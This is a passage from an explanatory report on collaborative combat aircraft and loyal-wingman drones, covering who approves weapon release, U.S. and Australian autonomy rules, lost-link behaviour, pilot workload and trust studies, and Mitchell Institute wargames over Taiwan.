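| Track | Software follows a track it receives | Super Hornet tracks; the E-7A operator can watch | Software shows targets on a map; people watch |
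| Target | Operator orders the attack | Trial planners had already chosen the shooter | Software recommends a weapon; operators approve |
| Engage | Aircraft carries out the firing sequence | E-7A operator approves; aircraft fires | Gun crew fires |
| Assess | No real target to check | Not disclosed who confirmed the hit | Not described |

The early steps determine what the person is approving. At Woomera, a crewed aircraft identified the drone, so the E-7A operator could rely on that crew's judgement as well as on data. The Army's operators approved targets that software had picked out, although they could look at the images themselves. The CCA shot did not test these early steps, because a digital target does not have to be distinguished from an airliner or a friendly fighter.

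The Army gave software the largest part in choosing a weapon but kept people at the last step. A howitzer crew can question an order before firing. Each armed robot at Capstone 4 had a gunner operating it by remote control.

Nobody is aboard a CCA or a Ghost Bat to do the same, so the timing of the approval matters more. In Boeing's list of events, the Ghost Bat moved into position before the E-7A operator authorised the shot, which left little time for the situation to change. Anduril did not say how long its CCA flew between the order to attack and the launch. If a wingman needs two minutes to reach a firing position, a target flying at 300 metres per second can travel 36 kilometres in that time, and a friendly aircraft may have come close to the target.

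The last step can also involve a decision to fire. If software classifies the first shot as a miss, the wingman could either request permission for a second shot or fire it under the original order. The public accounts of the three events do not show which it would do.

### Two statements about one missile

The U.S. Air Force described the human role in the July shot in two ways in an announcement that The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) covered on 15 July. It promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General White also said in the announcement that the test showed the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

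The two statements are easy to reconcile if the pilot approves each shot. The "sequence" is then the work between the order and the launch: reaching a good position, passing target data to the missile, checking that the missile is ready and releasing it. The "parameters" might be the distance at which to fire or the number of missiles to use. A pilot firing from a crewed fighter already leaves some of this work to software.

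White's words could also mean that the pilot approves limits within which the aircraft completes the shot. The pilot might set an area, a period of time and a type of target, and the aircraft would fire at whatever met those conditions. A human would still have decided, but perhaps before the target appeared. It would be an exaggeration to say that the decision to release that missile remained "exclusively" with the pilot.

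The more natural reading is that a human approves each shot. In July, an operator ordered an attack on a particular track, and the announcement calls CCAs "semi-autonomous", a term with a specific meaning in Pentagon policy. The Air Force had also said in February that it would use the weapons as it would on a crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

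In February, officials promised only that humans would keep the authority to release weapons during developmental testing, while the July promise has no end date. The Air Force has not published the parameters White mentioned. A test against one digital target cannot show which arrangement applies, because the aircraft would have fired under either.

### A second aircraft enters the block

Suppose two wingmen are patrolling a block of sky when one reports a hostile fighter, and the F-35 pilot approves an attack. If the pilot approves each shot, this means "shoot that aircraft". If the pilot approves limits, it might mean "for the next three minutes, shoot hostile fighters in this block". One wingman fires at the fighter in both cases. If another aircraft flies in a minute later, the wingmen need a new approval to shoot it in the first case, but in the second they can shoot without asking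 if they identify it as a hostile fighter.

| What happens next | Pilot approves each shot | Pilot approves limits |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer is a hostile fighter | Second wingman reports it and waits | Second wingman fires |
| The newcomer is a friendly jet with a broken transponder | Second wingman reports it and waits | Second wingman may fire if the software classifies the jet as hostile |
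| The link fails just before the newcomer arrives | Second wingman holds its fire | Second wingman may fire, and the pilot cannot stop it |

If the newcomer is a hostile fighter, it could fire first while the wingman waits for the pilot's answer. If the two aircraft are flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each and the pilot takes 15 seconds to answer, the gap between them shrinks by 9 kilometres.

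Waiting is useful because the pilot may have information the software lacks. For example, a friendly crew might have radioed that they were returning with damaged equipment. The pilot could connect that message with the unidentified aircraft, while the wingman might have only a radar contact that failed to answer an identification signal.

The pilot could also approve a particular target and let the software choose when to fire. That would save time without giving the wingman permission to shoot at the newcomer, but the software would still have to tell the two aircraft apart. If they flew close together and then separated, the software might attach the approved track to the wrong one and send the missile after an aircraft the pilot hadn't approved.

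### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

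Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize the selected ones and decide when to fire. The definition also covers missiles that lock on to a target after launch, as an AIM-120 can, if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the missile's sensor switches on. A wingman that finds a fighter, asks for approval and then times the shot itself would therefore be semi-autonomous.

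Permission to shoot "hostile fighters in this block" would not identify a specific group of targets under the directive. "A particular flight of enemy aircraft" counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets or a model of aircraft does not. The pilot in the example could approve an attack on two fighters flying together, and the wingmen could then shoot both. Attacking an unrelated fighter that arrived later would require a new decision.

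This rule is harder to apply when a group breaks up. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully. Aircraft would raise the same problem sooner, because two fighters flying in opposite directions at 250 metres per second each are 30 kilometres apart after a minute.

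Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). But most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

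Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that select and attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, to protect a crewed vehicle from a sudden or very large attack. Another covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. A CCA that automatically shot down a missile heading for its pilot's fighter, or for another CCA, might therefore not need the review, even though it had chosen its own target. The exemptions would not cover using the same software to hunt enemy fighters.

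The promise that a human will decide on every CCA weapon release is stricter than the directive, which would let the Air Force seek approval for more autonomy.

### How much judgement is "appropriate"?

The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define an appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 version made clear what the phrase meant or who would decide. It also criticised the change from "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, to "will".

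American officials have defended the vagueness. Tan cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that says the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a pilot may need to check less before approving a shot over an empty ocean than near an airline route. But a standard that changes with the circumstances is difficult for outsiders to apply. Nobody could use it to determine whether five seconds and a coloured symbol on a tablet are enough for a pilot to judge a target.

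Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and let them switch functions on and off. The services must also test weapons against opponents who adapt, and retest software after changes. Retesting could make it harder for the Experimental Operations Unit to correct a tactic overnight and fly it the next morning, as it hopes to do, although the directive encourages automated testing where feasible.

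These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide.

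The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also aims to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers".

Congress may add more detailed requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons worked against enemies that adapt, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

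The targeting records would be especially useful for loyal wingmen. If a missile hit the wrong aircraft, investigators could see from them whether the pilot chose it, the software confused two tracks, or the pilot approved limits that were too broad. The draft would not settle how much a pilot must know before approving a shot.

### Australia's rules

Australia's 2019 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons describes the country's general approach as a "system of control" that starts with a weapon's design and continues through testing, training and the orders for its use. On this view, a person's approval just before a shot is one safeguard among several. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its own directive requires legal reviews.

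The 2019 approach does not specify when a Ghost Bat operator should approve a shot, and Australia has no well-known counterpart to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares allied standards, and its title describes Australia's own as not yet chosen. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", and NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Both rely on the word "appropriate" in much the same way as the American directive does.

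The Woomera trial, in which an E-7A operator authorised the shot, is therefore the most specific public guide to Australian practice. But trials have their own safety rules, and the air force might allow something different in a war. Any difference would matter most if Australian and American crews controlled each other's aircraft, because a shot might then have to satisfy both countries' rules.

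### If the link fails

None of the three programs has publicly explained whether an armed machine would go ahead with an attack if it lost contact with its operator. General Kunkel has said only that a nearby crewed aircraft should make a CCA's link harder to cut.

Under an explicit rule in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, if an uncrewed aircraft lost its link, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard could not choose and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result because it makes no exception for lost links. The 2023 directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the failures that designers must prepare for.

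What a CCA may do under these rules depends on when the link fails.

- **Before the pilot selects a target:** the wingman can continue its patrol or go home, but it cannot attack.
- **After the order but before the launch:** it may complete the attack if the target, time and area still match the pilot's intentions. Otherwise it would normally have the choice of stopping or asking for new input. Without a link it can only stop.
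- **After the launch:** losing the pilot need not affect the missile, as long as the wingman can still send it target data.

The middle case is difficult because an order to attack becomes less reliable as it gets older, since the target moves and other aircraft may arrive. Designers could give each approval an expiry time of, say, 30 seconds. A limit that short would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft, but an enemy could then cancel an attack by jamming the link for only 30 seconds. A longer limit would have the opposite effects.

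The Air Force also promised in July that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That cannot be literally true when the aircraft's link has failed. The promise makes more sense if the operator's earlier instructions count as control, but then the quality of that control depends on how well planners foresaw the situation.

### Can a busy pilot say no?

Critics argue that human approval can become a formality. A pilot who is flying a fighter, talking on the radio and avoiding missiles may have only a few seconds to look at a symbol marked "hostile". If the software has been right many times before, the pilot will be inclined to press "approve".

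The attention a pilot can give each request to fire could greatly affect the number of mistaken shots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software sends 1,000 requests and 10 of them are for the wrong aircraft. If a human must approve every shot, a pilot with time to check might catch eight of those mistakes and allow two, while a distracted pilot might catch one and allow nine. The air forces would need real numbers to show how much protection the pilot provides.

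Human approval has failed in this way before. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and unlike a pilot commanding drones, they did not also have to fly an aircraft.

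*Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a similar concern from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a leading Air Force acquisition officer. On 1 December 2026, he warned that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators in general, then applied the concern to CCAs. Kunkel had been more optimistic in January 2025, when he said that, with simple autonomy and a little AI, the Air Force had reduced pilot workload enough for pilots to use the drones effectively. Neither man gave figures, and Kunkel was speaking before either CCA prototype had flown.

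Cropsey said that choosing what to shoot should be "largely intuitive" in the heat of battle, and compared a good interface to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. A simpler display would help a pilot who has too much to read, but it also means that someone has decided in advance what the pilot does not need to see. If the software is unsure whether a contact is hostile, a display that shows only a red symbol would hide that uncertainty, which is the pilot's best reason to refuse to fire.

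Another option is to give the decision to someone who is not flying the fighter. The E-7A operator had this role at Woomera. The drawbacks are the extra link and the risk that the operator knows less about what is happening around the fighter.

Requiring approval also protects against some mistakes even when the pilot is too busy to think, because the wingman cannot fire without an answer. With a human on the loop, it could fire anyway. The team may lose a chance to attack while it waits for approval, and the requirement offers much less protection if the pilot has fallen into the habit of approving everything.

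A pilot in an ordinary fighter also lacks perfect knowledge and, beyond visual range, relies on sensors and software to identify the target. A fair test of CCA approval would compare it with that pilot's decisions, not with those of an ideal human who never makes mistakes.

Such a test would not be hard to design. Evaluators could mix a few false targets into a simulated mission, vary how busy the pilots were and count how often they refused requests to fire on the false targets. They should also count refusals of genuine targets, because a pilot who refused every request would catch every mistake but be useless in a fight. None of the three programs has published such results.

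### Full autonomy and the "American way of war"

The Air Force's case for keeping a person in the loop is partly about values. Kunkel said in January 2025 that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The June memorandum similarly contrasts America with its competitors, which it accuses of using such technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

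Kunkel did not define the phrase, and taken literally it is broader than the policy. The directive sets out how autonomous weapons can be approved and exempts some defensive ones from senior review. Tan found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

The phrase makes more sense as a commitment about responsibility. If a pilot selects the target, a commander can ask that pilot why. If the pilot only approved limits, part of the explanation has to come from the people who wrote and tested the software, and it becomes harder to hold one person responsible. But the commitment depends on the Air Force's continued support. If its leaders later decided that they were losing too many aircraft by waiting for approval, the current directive would let them ask for permission to change the rule.

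## How many uncrewed aircraft can one pilot command?

In published experiments, one person could usually manage three or four uncrewed aircraft, but did worse when two needed attention at once. Officials and companies have suggested pairing each fighter with two to eight uncrewed aircraft. Only one fighter pilot is known to have directed any of the US Air Force's new CCAs in flight, and that pilot commanded a single aircraft. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback".

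### From two drones to eight

From 2022, Air Force leaders spoke of two to five CCAs for each fighter, and two seemed most likely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In late 2022 the Mitchell Institute recommended six or seven. In January 2025 General Kunkel said the Air Force had expected small ratios, but "it's bigger than we thought", which he credited to simple autonomy. The Air Force's number is classified.

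On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said that an F-35 could already control up to eight autonomous drones. He pointed to the aircraft's latest upgrade, which gives it more data processing, more storage and a connection to the cloud. Those features affect how many drones an F-35 can exchange messages with, but not how many its pilot can keep track of during a fight. Lockheed makes the F-35, so it benefits if air forces see it as a good command aircraft.

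Kunkel was speaking about pilots, and he based his statement on tests and simulations that the Air Force has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the pilots had to do, and the same ratio can describe very different jobs. A pilot can put eight wingmen into formation with one order, but if each wingman then finds a different contact, the pilot has eight reports to deal with.

As late as December 2026, Trevithick wrote that the number of CCAs the Air Force expects one person to manage was "not entirely clear".

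### Three drones against four opponents

The most relevant public experiment is a simulator study by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Nine former military pilots each fought four air battles against four opponents, flying a fighter while commanding three drones. They had ten minutes to destroy all four opponents before a friendly bomber came within the opponents' reach. The pilots gave the drones spoken orders, from "turn left" to "attack target".

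Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, then built a computer model of the experiment. They used video of the nine pilots to work out how long each task took and how often it succeeded. The model let them repeat the battle 1,000 times and run it again without the drones.

The pilot and drones together left an average of 1.58 of the four opponents alive and destroyed all four in 18.4 percent of runs. A pilot fighting alone left an average of 3.78 alive and never destroyed all four.

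This is a large difference, but the model compared four aircraft with one. Three extra armed aircraft ought to help, whether or not they have crews. Testing whether drones can replace crewed wingmen would require modeling four crewed fighters against the same opponents. A comparison at equal cost would also be useful. If each drone costs a third as much as a fighter, roughly the Air Force's ceiling for CCA, one fighter and three drones cost as much as two crewed fighters.

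The same problem affects the workload comparison. The lone pilot in the model had no wingmen to direct, whereas the leader of four crewed fighters has to talk to the other three pilots. Commanding drones might be harder or easier than that, and the model can't be used to tell which.

### How the model scores workload

Workload is the mental and physical demand on an operator. Researchers can ask operators to rate it, infer it from their performance or, as Andrews and colleagues did, predict it with a model.

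Their model scores each task for its demands on the pilot's sight, hearing, thinking, speech and hands. In Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, the thesis behind the model, the order "attack target 1" scores 4.3 for hearing, 4.6 for thinking and 2.0 for speech, or 10.9 in all. Pilots do several things at once, so the program adds the scores together:

*workload at a given moment = sum of the scores of all tasks under way*

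The researchers took their threshold for overload, a score of 60, from earlier studies. Listening to a radio call adds 6.6, enough to push a pilot at 54 past the threshold. In the run that Andrews and colleagues describe in detail, the score peaked at 61 during an attack, when the pilot was looking around, checking whether a target had been destroyed, steering the fighter and listening to the radio. A second radio call also took the score past 60. Without drones, the highest score was 47.

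Across 30 runs, the average workload, weighted by how long each score lasted, was 42.3 with drones and 33.8 without. An average this low can still include a minute of dangerously high workload. For example, a pilot who spent nine minutes at 40 and one minute at 61 would average 42.1.

The scores also leave out some of a real pilot's instrument checks and the physical strain of hard turns, both of which Andrews and colleagues expected to raise the workload. Each task has a set probability of success, so overload does not appear to make the model's pilot fight worse. If overload causes mistakes in practice, the model may overstate how well the team with drones performs.

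Andrews also could not check the scores against the pilots' own ratings. The nine pilots had filled in workload questionnaires, but they had all flown with three drones, so there was no easier or harder condition to compare.

### Do broader orders help?

In her thesis, Andrews also varied the kind of order the pilot gave.

| How the pilot fought | Opponents surviving, out of four | Average workload |
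|---|---|---|
| Own fighter only | 3.78 | 33.8 |
| Fighter and drones, steering orders | 2.47 | 43.2 |
| Fighter and drones, orders such as "intercept target 1" | 1.78 | 42.7 |
| Fighter and drones, orders such as "attack target 1" | 1.42 | 42.2 |
| Drones only, with a mixture of orders | 1.95 | 19.8 |

Broader orders made the team deadlier but barely changed the pilot's average workload. Andrews assumed that directing a drone takes 40 seconds with steering orders, 10 with an "intercept" order and 5 with an "attack" order, so the pilot got more done in the same time. She also assumed that the software would fight nearly as well as a pilot directing the drone, but the Air Force still has to find out whether it would.

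The time each order takes could explain how simple autonomy might raise the ratio so much:

*number of drones = time the pilot can spare ÷ time each drone needs*

Suppose each drone needs new directions every two minutes, and the pilot can spare 40 seconds of that. By Andrews's figures, the pilot could direct one drone by steering it, four with "intercept" orders or eight with "attack" orders. Taiclet's figure of eight is not absurd, but this calculation assumes that the drones need attention one after another, and in a fight several may need it at once.

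The last row of the table may be the most useful for planning. When the pilot only commanded the drones, the workload fell by more than half, and the team destroyed about 15 percent fewer opponents than in the original model, in which the pilot also fought. Some of the drop in workload is automatic, because Andrews removed the pilot's combat tasks from the model. Still, the result suggests that the best person to command a large group of wingmen may be someone who is not also fighting.

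Andrews concluded that one pilot could command "up to 3" drones with an acceptable workload. But three was the only number she modelled, so her results cannot show whether four would be too many. She identified the maximum as a question for future research.

### What happens to the pilot's own flying?

A pilot who manages the drones well may still fly the fighter badly. In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) tested this with 34 military aviators in F/A-18 simulators. Each aviator followed a computer-controlled leader in close formation for five minutes at a time, once with no other task, once while finding a ground target with the fighter's infrared camera, and once while supervising drones on a tablet.

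The drone task was fairly demanding and took at least 36 separate actions on the tablet. The pilot sent two reconnaissance drones to photograph four sites, searched the pictures for missile launchers and then sent attack drones to destroy the launchers. The simulated enemy always shot down the first two of the four attack drones.

The pilots flew farther behind the leader when they had an extra task. McMullen and Grass excluded one pilot who had not followed the instructions. The other 33 flew an average of 166 feet (51 metres) behind the leader with no extra task, 238 feet (73 metres) with the camera and 281 feet (86 metres) with the drones. Their distance also varied most when they supervised drones. About three-quarters of the pilots completed the drone task.

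The pilots had between 400 and 3,200 flying hours, but those with more hours did not keep formation significantly better while supervising drones. The pilots also rated the workload of the camera and drone tasks very similarly, even though they flew less steadily with the drones. A pilot who says the workload is fine may therefore not have noticed that they are flying less steadily.

The evidence that both tasks made formation flying worse is stronger than the evidence for a difference between them. The pilots had years of practice with the camera but had only just learned to use the tablet. Among the roughly three-quarters of pilots who flew the newer type of simulator, the difference in average distance between the tasks was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers also had to copy the distances from replays by hand and smooth out errors in the recordings.

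Close formation is an unusually strict test, and a fighter directing drones in combat would normally have more room. But a pilot who drifts back 115 feet in a simulator may be missing other things too. McMullen and Grass argued from their results for a second crew member to manage the drones while the pilot flies.

### One, three or five aircraft

A NASA experiment, reported by Monk, Rorie and colleagues in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, is one of the few to have varied the number of aircraft. Drone pilots on the ground controlled one, three and five simulated Reapers, in varying order. Fifteen pilots took part according to the method section, or sixteen according to the summary. In each 40-minute session, the pilots sent the aircraft to circle over assigned places for four or five minutes and kept them away from other traffic.

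| Aircraft per pilot | Missions completed | Missions per aircraft | Extra time circling | Conflicts that became too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 16 seconds | 0 of 86 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 76 seconds | 1 of 90 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 214 seconds | 2 of 89 |

Safety remained good, mainly because an alarm sounded whenever another aircraft came too near. The pilots were less efficient because nothing reminded them that an aircraft had finished its mission. When they had five aircraft to watch, they left each one circling for an average of more than three and a half minutes too long.

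Even so, five aircraft completed more missions than three. The second and third aircraft each added about 3.2 missions, while the fourth and fifth each added about 1.7. An air force might accept the smaller gain if the aircraft were cheap, but the pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

They had particular trouble when two aircraft ran into conflicts at the same time. They responded to the one on their main display in about 17 seconds but took nearly 30 to respond to the other.

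Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a similar weakness in a 2025 study. Certified pilots supervised four simulated firefighting aircraft while listening to radio instructions. They managed all four, even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. The researchers measured heart rate, pupil size and voice and asked the pilots for ratings, but the university's account gives no figures.

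These results are hard to apply directly to a fighter pilot. The pilots in the NASA study had to set each route and time each mission with a stopwatch, which a CCA's mission autonomy would do for them. That suggests a fighter pilot could handle more than three. On the other hand, the NASA pilots were not under fire or flying an aircraft of their own.

Commanding many more aircraft would probably be a different kind of job. Aerospace America reported on research at NASA's Langley centre, where operators looked at mock-up displays for ten aircraft and worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. One of them, Michael Politowicz, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

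In field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military operations, reports that the person's workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. At that scale, a supervisor can direct the group as a whole but cannot give each machine much individual attention. That might be acceptable for a search, but it would be a poor arrangement if each machine needed permission to fire.

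### Two fighters and two drones over Florida

Real fighters have directed more than one drone at a time, but public accounts differ on the details. Hodges (2025) reported in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E "each controlled two" XQ-58A drones in an air combat exercise at Eglin Air Force Base. Trimble described a single pair of drones in *Crewed Fighters Control Uncrewed XQ-58As In Latest USAF Demo*. Both accounts could be right if the pilots took turns. If they shared the pair at the same time, the ratio was only one drone per fighter.

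Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) describes what appears to be the same exercise, with two fighters and two XQ-58s in a simulated battle beyond visual range. The exercise was mainly meant to study the pilots' workload and their awareness of what was happening around them, but the Air Force has released no workload scores. The test team recommended ways to show pilots what the software is doing and what it will do next.

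The two fighters could have provided a useful comparison, because the F-16C has one seat and the F-15E has two. If the F-15E's crew found the drones much easier to handle, that would support McMullen and Grass's case for a second crew member. It would also raise concerns about using the single-seat F-22 and F-35 this way.

### Too little trust and too much

Trust affects how many wingmen a pilot can command, because a pilot who trusts them less spends more time checking on them. Suppose each check takes two seconds. A pilot who checks each of three wingmen every ten seconds spends 60 percent of the time on them, but one who checks every 30 seconds spends only 20 percent. The second pilot could command more aircraft but would be slower to notice if one did something wrong. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, meaning that a pilot relies on the software only as far as its real ability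 justifies.

Search (2026), a test pilot, wrote in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that his greatest challenge in testing CCAs came when "a single keystroke" changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler.

The Air Force hopes to build trust in the drones through repetition, much of it in simulators. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reported that officials want every crew sharing the airspace to have this trust, since all the crews depend on the drones to stay in their assigned areas. Repetition gives pilots good reason to trust the software in situations they have practised, but it can also make them complacent.

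*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon research information centre, attributes a series of Patriot friendly-fire incidents to air defence crews' excessive trust in the system, which made a weapon that required human approval autonomous in practice. It also lists poor understanding of the system and inadequate training among the causes of such accidents.

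DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tried to measure pilots' trust in the software during flight, because what pilots say about their trust may differ from what they do. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The pilots were supposed to leave the dogfighting to the software and concentrate on managing the wider battle. Where they looked was a useful clue, since a pilot who keeps glancing outside to check the manoeuvres probably doesn't trust the software much, and one who never looks may trust it too much.

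SoarTech, a DARPA contractor, built a model of pilots' trust from the physical measurements and records of how the pilots used the system. The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Without that comparison, researchers can tell that a pilot's trust has risen but not whether the software's abilities justify the increase.

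Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a way of guiding pilots' attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during real air combat manoeuvres, while the experiment simulated software control of the aircraft. With the attention aid, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The lower workload is encouraging because an aid that only prompted pilots to check more often might have added to their work.

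The experiment concerned the pilots' own aircraft, not wingmen. Inside an aircraft, a pilot can feel a hard turn and see the horizon move, which gives some independent evidence of what the software is doing. With a wingman 50 kilometres ahead, the pilot has only the reports on the tablet, and much of that information comes from the machine the pilot is trying to judge.

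## Do wargames show that mixed teams win more?

Wargames by the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, show that experienced planners want large numbers of drones, but they don't show that mixed teams win more often. In its games about a war over Taiwan, players sent cheap drones ahead of crewed fighters as decoys, jammers, sensors and missile carriers. The institute has published the players' plans and requests, but no win rates or loss counts.

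### How a wargame reaches a result

In a wargame, people play the commanders of opposing sides in an imagined conflict. The blue team usually plays the friendly force and the red team the enemy. Once both have chosen their moves, an umpire may judge the outcome, the organisers may roll dice against a table of odds, or a computer model may calculate the losses. All three methods need assumptions about how well each weapon works, and there are no combat records to base them on if the aircraft does not exist yet.

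A single assumption about the enemy's sensors can decide a wargame's outcome, even when the friendly plan stays the same. Suppose 24 fighters and 96 drones fly into defended airspace, and the enemy fires 20 missiles, half of which hit. If the enemy cannot tell drones from fighters, about four missiles go towards fighters and destroy two. If the enemy can tell them apart, all 20 go towards fighters and destroy ten.

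Organisers also tend to run a game only once or a few times, so one player's bold decision can change the result. A computer simulation can repeat a battle 1,000 times, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's model of one pilot and three drones did, but it needs the same kind of assumptions and will not produce a new plan. Wargames are therefore better for producing ideas than for measuring how well those ideas work.

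### Three teams over Taiwan

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a July 2023 wargame set in 2030. Experts from the Air Force and industry formed three blue teams, and each planned the first two days of an air campaign and then the next two weeks.

- **The sweep team** had to clear the way for American strikes by attacking Chinese fighters and the KJ-500, a radar aircraft that directs long-range missiles.
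- **The protection team** defended American radar aircraft and refuelling tankers against those missiles.
- **The suppression team** attacked the air defences of three groups of Chinese warships.

The players chose from ten imaginary drones in three price bands: $2–15 million, $15–40 million and more than $40 million.

| Type of drone | Number requested for the first two days |
|---|---|
| Expendable, with two air-to-air missiles | 402 |
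| Jammer | 88 |
| Sensor and communications relay | 30 |
| Reusable, with six air-to-air missiles | 18 |
| Reusable, with six missiles for attacking air defences | 18 |
| Carrier of two anti-ship missiles | 6 |
| Two supersonic types costing over $40 million | 0 |
| Two types that attack surface targets with loitering munitions | 0 |

None of the players wanted the most expensive drones, because they thought the Air Force would do better to spend that much on more F-35s. Their favourite was a single-use drone about the size of a long-range cruise missile. It had no landing gear and would be launched from B-52 bombers, F-15EX fighters or the ground. For the following two weeks, the teams asked for more of the mid-priced reusable types.

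The game is therefore weaker support for the current CCA program than it first appears. The two aircraft in production take off from and land on runways, and their price is capped at about $30 million. The teams also requested 562 drones for two days of fighting, more than the Air Force's planned minimum of 500 by 2032.

The sweep team first sent in 110 of the expendable drones and 30 jammers. Some would listen for enemy aircraft and share what they found. Others would fly in groups of four to look like fighters, so that Chinese crews would reveal their positions and waste missiles. A third group would wait for KJ-500s in what the team called "aerial minefields". Crewed fighters came in the second wave, with two reusable drones for each F-22 or F-35.

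The protection team timed its second wave to arrive when the Chinese fighters that had responded to the first were low on fuel. The suppression team used jammers to provoke the warships into turning on their radars, then attacked from several directions with F-35s and armed drones.

*Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations*, the Mitchell Institute's summary of the game, says that the blue teams and a red team responded to each other's moves, but it mentions no umpire or scoring system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, participants later said that the drones had made China use up large numbers of missiles and had sharply reduced the risk to crewed aircraft. These are the players' impressions, unsupported by counts or a run of the same battle without drones. The magazine also reported that drones without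 enough stealth to survive played little part, so the result depended heavily on how much stealth the organisers gave each type.

### Running out of missiles

The next exercise, on 16–18 July 2024, was about whether the Air Force could keep such a force supplied. It had more than 60 participants, including staff from the Air Force's transport command and observers from Britain and Australia, according to the Mitchell Institute (2024).

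*Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) describes a wargame in which three teams with much the same missions as before chose from eleven drone types. They had to support two large strikes on Chinese ships each day and maintain pressure between them. The teams first planned as if supplies were unlimited. Logistics experts then worked out the fuel, weapons, people and transport aircraft the plans would need in the first week, and the teams looked for ways to reduce the risks from Chinese missile attacks.

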